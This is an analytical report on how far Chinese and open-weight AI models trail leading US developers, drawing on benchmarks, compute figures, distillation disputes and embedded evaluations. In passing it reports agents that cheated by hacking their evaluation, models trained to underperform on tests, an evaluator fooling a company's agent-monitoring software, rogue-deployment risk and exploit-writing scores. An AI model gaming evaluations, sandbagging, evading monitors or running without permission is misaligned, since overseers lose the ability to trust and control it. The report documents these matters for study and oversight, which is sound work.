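The first two rows cover almost the same years, but the second lag is twice as long as the first, partly because the rule for ties differs. A fixed margin of one point is much stricter than Epoch AI's statistical test, because the uncertainty in a score is usually two or three points. American open-weight models also shortened the first lag. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, so for a few weeks open-weight models had no measurable lag, while Chinese models still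 did.

The longest lag in Epoch AI's figures for China, 14 months, comes from a single case. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. An average that includes 2023 is therefore a poor guide to the present lag, even though the method is sound.

The difference between CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag in the spring of 2026 and Epoch AI's estimate of four months mostly disappears when both use the same model and the same rule. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2. GPT-5 had passed that score in August 2025, about eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out, which is close to CAISI's estimate. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0, and its lag by the same rule was only five months.

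A difference of less than two points, smaller than the margin of error, thus changed the lag by three and a half months. The best score had barely moved between August and November 2025, so any model that scored just below the November high looked as old as GPT-5. When the leader improves in steps, lags based on dates can be very sensitive to small differences in score. Averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does, reduces the problem.

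CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the lag also depends on the skill. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would have meant a lag of at most two months. But on CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

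The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, looked only at cybersecurity. It gave models short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the leading open-weight models. Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465* that this was the institute's first public analysis of the gap, and that it found the gap had shrunk during the year. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

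Taken together, the estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models about five to eight months behind the best released US models in the first half of 2026. The lower figures come mainly from public tests or generous treatment of ties. The lag may have shrunk since then. In Raschka's December comparison, which uses a different scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind. That comparison does not show how the model would do on CAISI's private tests, where earlier Chinese models lost much of their apparent progress.

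### Kimi K3 and exploit development

In July 2026, Kimi K3 was close behind the leading models by most general measures. Epoch AI gave it a score of 157.3, about five points below Claude Fable 5, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had models with higher scores. The score gap and the release dates both imply a lag of a little over four months.

A week after Kimi K3's release, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack the browser, and its score depends on how far it gets. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, the leading US models 76.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%.

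The difference was greatest at the most dangerous stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target's computer. The leading US models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 on none. In a second test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the US models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could carry out the attack, but not reliably.

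The gap in exploit development is larger than ECI scores would predict. Kimi K3 is about five points above GLM-5.2 on the index, and Claude Fable 5 is about five points above Kimi K3. If the slope implied by the two Chinese models' ExploitBench results, about 0.07, also held for the leading US models, they would have scored about 41%, but they scored 76%. This is a rough calculation from two models, and the institutes may have included US models stronger than Fable 5, but a small error in the slope could not explain a difference this large.

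The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit development. The explanation fits Kimi K3's results, but it doesn't seem to apply to Chinese models generally, since GLM-5.2 was closer to the US frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

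A large gap in ability can correspond to a short gap in time. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 12 weeks before Kimi K3, scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier tests. US developers had therefore passed Kimi K3's level at least 12 weeks before its release, though the tests don't show how much earlier. If US models were improving very quickly at writing exploits, they could have gone from 32% to 76% in a few months. A report that gave only the time lag would leave out how much more the newest models could do.

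Which gap matters also depends on who is using the models. The institutes turned off the filters around the US models to measure their capabilities, so the 76.2% score is closer to what the developers could achieve than to what an ordinary customer could. Kimi K3 helped with the attacks without refusing, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. Although it scored only 32.2%, it may be more useful than the US models to a criminal whom the US companies would block.

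## What public tests miss and what compute figures add

The published estimates leave out unreleased models, so they can get a lead wrong even if every score is accurate.

### Unreleased models

After holding back Mythos, Anthropic had three newer models by early November that the public could not use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. Model 2 had been trained for more than three months when METR described it on 5 November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out four days later and may have been one of the three.

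Such delays can be added to a measured lag:

real lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Release dates understate the US lead if US developers hold their models back for longer than Chinese developers do. If a Chinese model comes out five months after the US model it matches, but the US developer held its model back for four months and the Chinese developer for one, the real lag is eight months. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, which was unreleased in May 2026, but gives it no ECI score, so it doesn't affect the average lag between open and closed models. That average is four months, or six if ties are excluded, and is probably too low if unreleased models are counted. ChinaTalk's allowance of two months for unreleased US models would raise it to six or eight. The correction would shrink if Chinese developers started holding their models back for as long.

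In October, OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually good view of an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Outsiders couldn't run the model, but they could check its proofs. According to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. Without that total, outsiders couldn't have known how often the model failed. The results also don't show how far ahead OpenAI was, because a rival's unreleased model might have solved many of the same problems.

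Unreleased models also affect estimates of how fast a developer is improving. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and found that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). An earlier estimate, which left out the newest internal models, was about 1.7, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A year at these rates equals about 23 and 20 months of progress at the old speed, respectively.

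That difference is well within the margin of error. The unreleased models matter more for the trend, because they continue the faster climb. This makes it much less plausible that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Zvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that.

### Inflated and withheld scores

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks in ways that help much less with real work. If a follower does this more than the leader, the lead looks smaller than it is. Open-weight models lag about four months more on private tests than on public ones, which gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be.

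Models can also inflate their scores without their developers intending it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that at first looked successful but in which agents had cheated, including by hacking the evaluation. A tester who checks only the final answer would count those runs as passes.

METR's study of Anthropic may contain another sign that developers tune their models to benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included models from all developers, progress had become only 1.4 times as fast. One explanation is that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Another is that Anthropic's older scores were too low, in which case some of its apparent speed-up isn't real. These have nearly opposite implications for Anthropic's lead, and the scores alone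 don't show which is right.

A developer might also want a low score. If the law restricted companies whose models reached a certain capability, a company could train its model to underperform on the relevant tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model some extra training on the tested skill, which should bring out any hidden ability. They could also have AI systems search the company's research for signs that it had trained the model to fail. Both checks need access that an ordinary customer doesn't have.

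Developers sometimes deliberately limit a model's skills. Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points it could have gained. The lower score fairly measures what the released model can do, but it understates what Moonshot could build, since the company could include the material next time.

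### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders can correct for some of these problems if they work inside the company. In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators with employee-like access, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-level access. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have made a weaker commitment. All six companies signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but the agreement doesn't by itself give anyone that access.

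| Evaluator | Company | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward |
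| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

METR's access at Anthropic is the widest given to an outside evaluator. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what was removed. SecureBio, by contrast, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

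OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. The company offers its assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the projects are short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

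Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which employees Apollo's team may speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reaches a similar conclusion. It welcomes the projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, partly because the assessors can't read the company's internal messages. Transluce also can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn about the models that outside tests miss.

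Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they have other significant business with.

No project at either company is mainly meant to measure a lead. The best evidence that an evaluator could measure one comes from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, which began before the embedded programme. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. Such access can change a judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's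 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, but those details may also be the best evidence of why the company is ahead and how long its lead might last. An evaluator may therefore publish a conclusion about speed that outsiders cannot check.

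For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether those companies' AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down.

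METR used its own benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure. One of its researchers also worked inside Anthropic and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software that monitors the company's agents. The software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also covered the researcher's notes. METR depended on the companies for other evidence, including their accounts of how they had trained and used agents.

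The report gives good reason to think that the agents of early 2026 could not carry out a large, lasting rogue deployment. It can't show the same for later agents, and METR expected the danger to grow within months. The report also included no Chinese developers, so it couldn't measure the US lead over China.

### Three kinds of compute

Compute offers another way to estimate a lead without testing the models. The term can mean the compute used to train a particular model, a developer's or country's stock of chips, or its capacity to run AI agents.

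Training compute is the total work done to train a model, and the number of chips a developer uses affects how fast it can do that work. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations (FLOP) a second, or about 3.5 × 10^19 a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which would take 100,000 such chips 19 days. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2.5, which would take 10,000 chips 17 days. A developer with a tenth of the chips can therefore finish a training run about a tenth the size in a similar time. The size of one training run is also weak evidence of how many chips a developer has, because developers need other chips for experiments and for serving customers.

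How many agents a company can run at once depends on its chips, their memory and how much work the model does at each step. Suppose two companies have equally good models and each agent needs one chip. If one company has 1.1 million chips and its rival has 100,000, the first can run 11 times as many agents. Their models would get the same test scores, but the first company could search for software flaws or run experiments on a much larger scale. If the rival made its model efficient enough to run ten agents on each chip, most of that advantage would disappear.

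### The compute gap between the United States and China

Anthropic's paper on 2028 cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. These estimates and the earlier ones for countries and developers give very different ratios.

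| What the estimate compares | US advantage |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 |
| Nvidia's output and Huawei's, 2027 | 50 to 1 |
| All compute in each country, November 2025 | About 10 to 1 |
| Compute of the top developers in each country | About 16 to 1 |
| Compute available to each country under tighter US controls | About 11 to 1 |

The first two rows count a year's production, not the chips already in use. A large difference in production takes years to show up fully in the stock. If one country has 100 units of compute and another has 10, and they add 100 and 4 in a year, their totals become 200 and 14. The first country added 25 times as much as the second, but the ratio between their totals rises only from 10 to about 14.

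The output of Huawei and Nvidia also differs from the supply of chips in their home countries. Chinese developers use chips from Nvidia and from Chinese makers other than Huawei, and Anthropic says they get around export controls. Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, while Google and Amazon make their own chips. The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 depend on both companies meeting their production plans, and they count only raw processing performance, not the differences in memory that matter for running agents. The 11 to 1 estimate is better suited to comparing countries, but it depends on a policy the United States may not adopt. Anthropic uses both studies to argue for that policy.

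### How an 11-fold ratio becomes a lag of months

A large compute ratio can go with a short lag. GPT-5 used about 11.4 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, but Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months later and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5.

Part of the explanation is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. DeepSeek used almost the same training compute for its May 2025 version of R1 and V3.2, released that December, but V3.2 scored 4.3 points higher. Unless the gain is an error in the scores, nearly all of it must come from better methods, better data or distillation.

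The other part is diminishing returns. Each further gain of the same size seems to require multiplying compute by roughly the same factor, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP adds about as many points as going from 10^24 to 10^25, although it takes ten times as much additional compute.

A rough calculation can combine the two effects. Suppose that the training compute of leading models grows fourfold a year and that better methods make each unit of it three times as useful. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year. Since the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth

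14 ÷ log10(12) = about 13 points

Kimi K2.5 had 0.47 years of newer methods to draw on.

| Step | Calculation | GPT-5's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | 13 × log10(11.4) | 13.7 |
| Kimi K2.5's newer methods | 13 × log10(3^0.47) | −2.9 |
| Expected gap | 13.7 − 2.9 | 10.8 |
| Measured gap | 150.0 − 148.2 | 1.8 |

The first row shows the effect of diminishing returns. An 11-fold compute advantage adds about 14 points, equal to only a year of progress at the frontier. If effective compute grew sixfold a year instead of 12-fold, the same advantage would equal 16 months of progress, and at 20-fold it would equal about ten months.

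Kimi K2.5 still scored nine points higher than the calculation predicts. Errors in its score can't explain this, because even the bottom of its 90% interval is only five points below GPT-5. Moonshot may have copied much from stronger models or used its compute unusually well. Epoch AI also labels its figure for GPT-5's training compute speculative, so the real compute ratio could be smaller.

Differences between US developers show how unreliable such predictions are. By Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for both models, xAI used nearly eight times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, released a month later. The same calculation predicts that Grok 4 would score about 11 points higher than GPT-5, but it scored 2.6 points lower. That error is larger than the one for Kimi K2.5, so it would be a mistake to treat all of the difference between Chinese models' predicted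 and actual scores as evidence of distillation.

Compute figures are more useful for limiting guesses about models that outsiders can't test. If outsiders knew that a developer could spare 100,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 90 days, they could work out that any training run it hid in that time used at most about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly five times as much as GPT-5's. By the same rough calculation, the extra compute would add about nine points. But the developer could have gained many more points from better methods. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, so someone tracking only the size of its training runs would have missed it.

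## Whether leads last, shrink or grow

The main evidence that leads shrink is that the best-scoring model changes every few weeks and developers that fall behind usually close part of the gap. The evidence that leads compound is newer and comes mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models now help build their successors.

### Who has led and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader between then and the summer of 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

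These figures count models, and a new leading model often comes from the same company as the previous one. The table tracks the highest scores in the data that Epoch AI published with its record.

| Top model | Developer | Took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
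| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | Still ahead when the data end |

Only two of these six changes moved the lead to another company. OpenAI held it for all but 23 days from August 2025 to the early summer of 2026, when the data end, but some of its margins were tiny. GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day, by 0.3 points, and GPT-5.5 Pro beat Claude Fable 5 by the same margin. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), however, describes a near-consensus among industry insiders that Anthropic had pulled ahead by early 2026 in the areas that mattered, especially programming.

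The Decoder offers two possible explanations for GPT-4's long stay at the top: GPT-4 was exceptional for its time, and competition has since become much fiercer. Faster progress has probably also shortened later stays. The best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, and when scores rise faster, new models overtake the leader sooner. If every developer released models twice as often, the median stay would roughly halve without any developer catching up.

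Short stays at the top are therefore weak evidence that gaps are shrinking, but better evidence against the idea that any speed-up favours the leader. The faster progress since 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, and several other developers released their own within months.

### Recovering lost ground

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, November 2026) looks more directly at whether followers catch up. It uses ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On LM Arena's Elo-type scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

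The three researchers followed eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. Whenever one of 12 developers released a new model, they compared its improvement in each category with how far behind the developer had been:

improvement = η + γ + βg + error

Here g is the developer's gap to its best rival before the release. The term η captures each developer's usual rate of improvement in each category, and γ removes progress that all developers made in the same quarter. If β is positive, developers improve more when they are further behind.

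Raman and colleagues estimated β at 0.48, with a margin of error of about 0.23. This means that a developer ten points further behind in a category gained about 4.8 points more with its next model. The relationship was positive for ten of the 12 developers and strongest among weaker models. Luck could explain some of the relationship, since an unluckily low rating for one model makes the next look like a big improvement, but the researchers' checks suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

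β can be positive even if followers never close the gap. Suppose a developer normally trails by 50 points, slips to 60 and then recovers to 50. The recovery would count as catching up in the regression, even if the developer always stayed 50 points behind after that.

The study's other main result is stronger evidence that leads fade. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the top model and the tenth fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61% and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the top also grew 2.4-fold, so the gaps didn't shrink just because the leading companies filled the list with several models each.

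However, LM Arena measures what voters prefer. If two models answer an ordinary question well, voters may not notice that only one of them could do a week of programming unaided. Raman and colleagues also found that developers kept some distinct strengths while their overall ratings converged, so a company could lose its general lead and still be well ahead in one skill.

### When a spending advantage stops mattering

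Whether a gap closes can depend entirely on how people measure it. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips and better methods. If their effective compute starts at C0 and grows by a factor of b a year for the leader and a smaller factor a for the follower, the gap after t years is

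P(b^t C0) − P(a^t C0)

where P is the level of performance that a given amount of compute produces.

If P has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the end, because the leader runs out of room to improve and the follower keeps improving. If P has no limit, the gap closes only when

P(C)/ln(ln C) → 0 as C grows

provided that P grows smoothly enough. The double logarithm rises extremely slowly. Going from 10^25 to 10^50 units of compute adds only 0.69 to it, so a measure without a limit has to grow even more slowly than that for the gap to close. If performance rises in line with ln C, the gap is proportional to t ln(b/a) and gets bigger every year. The ECI behaves roughly like this.

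The same models can converge on one measure while diverging on another. Fogelson and colleagues' examples are the success rate on a fixed set of tasks, which can't exceed 100%, and the length of task a model can complete, which has no obvious limit. If a task consists of separate steps that must all succeed, and the chance of an error at each step is ε, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps.

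In the invented case below, both developers start with an error rate of 10% per step. Each year, the follower cuts its error rate to half of the previous year's, and the leader cuts its own to a quarter.

| Year | Follower's success on a ten-step task | Leader's success | Follower's task length at 50% success | Leader's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 1 | 60% | 78% | 14 | 27 |
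| 4 | 94% | 99.6% | 111 | 1,774 |
| 6 | 98.4% | 99.98% | 443 | About 28,000 |

The leader's advantage in success rate grows to 18 percentage points in the first year and then shrinks to less than two. Its advantage in task length grows from twofold to 64-fold. The follower also falls further behind in time, matching the leader's year-one error rate one year late and the year-four rate four years late.

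The right measure depends on what the lead is for. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a better chess program has no added value against people, though it can still beat the smartphone. A criminal who wants to reproduce a known software flaw may need only a fixed level of skill, which cheap models will eventually reach. An attacker trying to get past a defender who also has AI may benefit from every further improvement. Where the best model wins everything, even a tiny lead can be enough.

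The argument that gaps close on bounded measures is more useful for predicting influence than for ruling out control. Customers may stop paying extra once several models do a job almost perfectly, but the arguments about military domination concern a leader's strength relative to its rivals. A leader might also use its advantage before the gap closes.

Fogelson and colleagues assume that everyone gets the same improvements in chips and methods. They acknowledge that companies can keep discoveries secret, which would slow the follower. But the gap on a bounded measure would still close eventually, as long as some progress reached the follower.

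### How followers catch up

Chinese developers have not fallen years behind the leaders, despite having far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Followers can make up for some of this shortfall by copying the leaders' methods, hiring people who know those methods, or using the leaders' models.

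A developer often needs only a little public information to rebuild a method. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. Reasoning models spread in a similar way. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for o1. Knowing that a method works also saves a follower from spending money on failed ideas.

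Copying still takes time. If a training run lasts three months, a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still be at least three months behind. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying hasn't let them skip most of the research.

Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, but they move from followers to leaders as well as from leaders to followers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Leaders can also study followers' published methods and open-weight models. Epoch AI doubts that copying or hiring favors followers enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

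Theft could close a gap much faster, because someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets all of its capabilities. The thief would still need researchers and compute to build the next model. Distillation is slower and transfers less of the model's capability, but a follower can do it through an ordinary customer account.

Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation helps about as much as a several-fold increase in compute, but less than a tenfold one. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by a hundred or more on one mathematics benchmark, but only by several times on a set of difficult science questions. Smaller models also learn less of the original model's ability. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, while the largest distilled model scored 62.1% and the smallest 33.8%.

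Distillation therefore helps a follower get near the leader but is much less useful for overtaking it. To overtake the leader, a follower needs better ideas of its own or more compute.

### How much of the catch-up is distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

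These totals imply very different amounts of help. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), about 7,700 per exchange. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.2 billion. A developer can distil R1 with around four billion tokens, so MiniMax probably had enough material to improve its models noticeably. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude seem too few to explain much of its progress. But Anthropic could count only the campaigns it detected against its own models.

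On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of distillation, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three Anthropic had accused. They described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of also targeting Gemini, GPT and Grok, and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them.

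China rejected the accusations and replied that many AI companies use distillation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society called the accusations "still contested" in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. They also mostly concern what the companies took, and even a complete list of exchanges wouldn't show how good the companies' models would have been without them.

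Anthropic claims that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and uses this to defend export controls. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren thinks that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but that Chinese developers would not slow down much without them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher cited by Epoch AI, similarly points out that a strong reasoning model usually also needs a lot of trial-and-error training, which the follower has to do itself.

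Distillation's share of the catch-up is therefore unknown. Measuring it would require training the same model with and without the copied outputs, which the Chinese developers are best placed to do. US companies could cut off much of the supply of those outputs by keeping their best models internal. This would substantially widen the Chinese lag if Anthropic is right, but change it little if Beren is.

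### Whether AI is making leads grow

Leaders had some compounding advantages before AI could do much research. A successful company attracts customers, investors and skilled staff, who help it succeed again. In the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts expected this to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead and make it very hard for competitors to catch up. It added that only Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos for general programming, so the company might also develop its next models faster.

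By November, Google was close behind the two leaders and ahead of them on some tasks, which Second Thoughts had not expected. The lag of open-weight models has also been fairly steady. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 was four months, only slightly longer than its October 2025 estimate. These figures don't rule out that leads compound, but any such effect was too weak to be obvious in released models.

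The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to research, according to Zvi, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. This supports part of the compounding view, which also requires Anthropic's rivals to benefit less. A study of one company can't show that. METR estimated slower improvement for all developers together, which might indicate a growing gap, but the difference could also come from how developers tune their models to benchmarks.

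Earlier estimates of AI's effect on research relied heavily on what employees said. METR (2026) noted in July that Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos, while a separate survey found about a twofold gain. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were adding eight times as many lines of code. METR urged caution about all three figures, because people misjudge their own productivity and more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

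OpenAI's data from November avoid that problem. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen:

average probability given to the correct token = e^(−loss)

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its recent models. The geometric average probability therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. These differences are small, but OpenAI found that new abilities appeared as the loss fell, including those behind its models' recent results in mathematics.

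METR calculated in November that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although the usual relationship between compute and loss would have predicted a slowdown. The earlier period was unusually slow, however. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI was making most of its progress in later stages of training. The sevenfold figure therefore greatly overstates how much faster the models as a whole were improving. OpenAI also measured loss on a small amount of text, so part of the change could be measurement error.

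The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits its faster progress mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. The data show that OpenAI sped up, but not whether its lead over anyone grew. Anthropic also sped up that year, so the two companies may have moved ahead together.

Tests of models' research skills give mixed results. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 choose experiments and draw conclusions in eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

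This is evidence of faster research for anyone who can use such a model. Once Anthropic sells it, rival companies may benefit too, though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. A gap could open in the months before release, when rivals can't use the model. If the doubling continued, a company with a four-month head start on its own model would be about 2.5 times as efficient at choosing experiments as a rival using the previous model. That could help a leader extend its lead, unless the rival had an equally good internal model.

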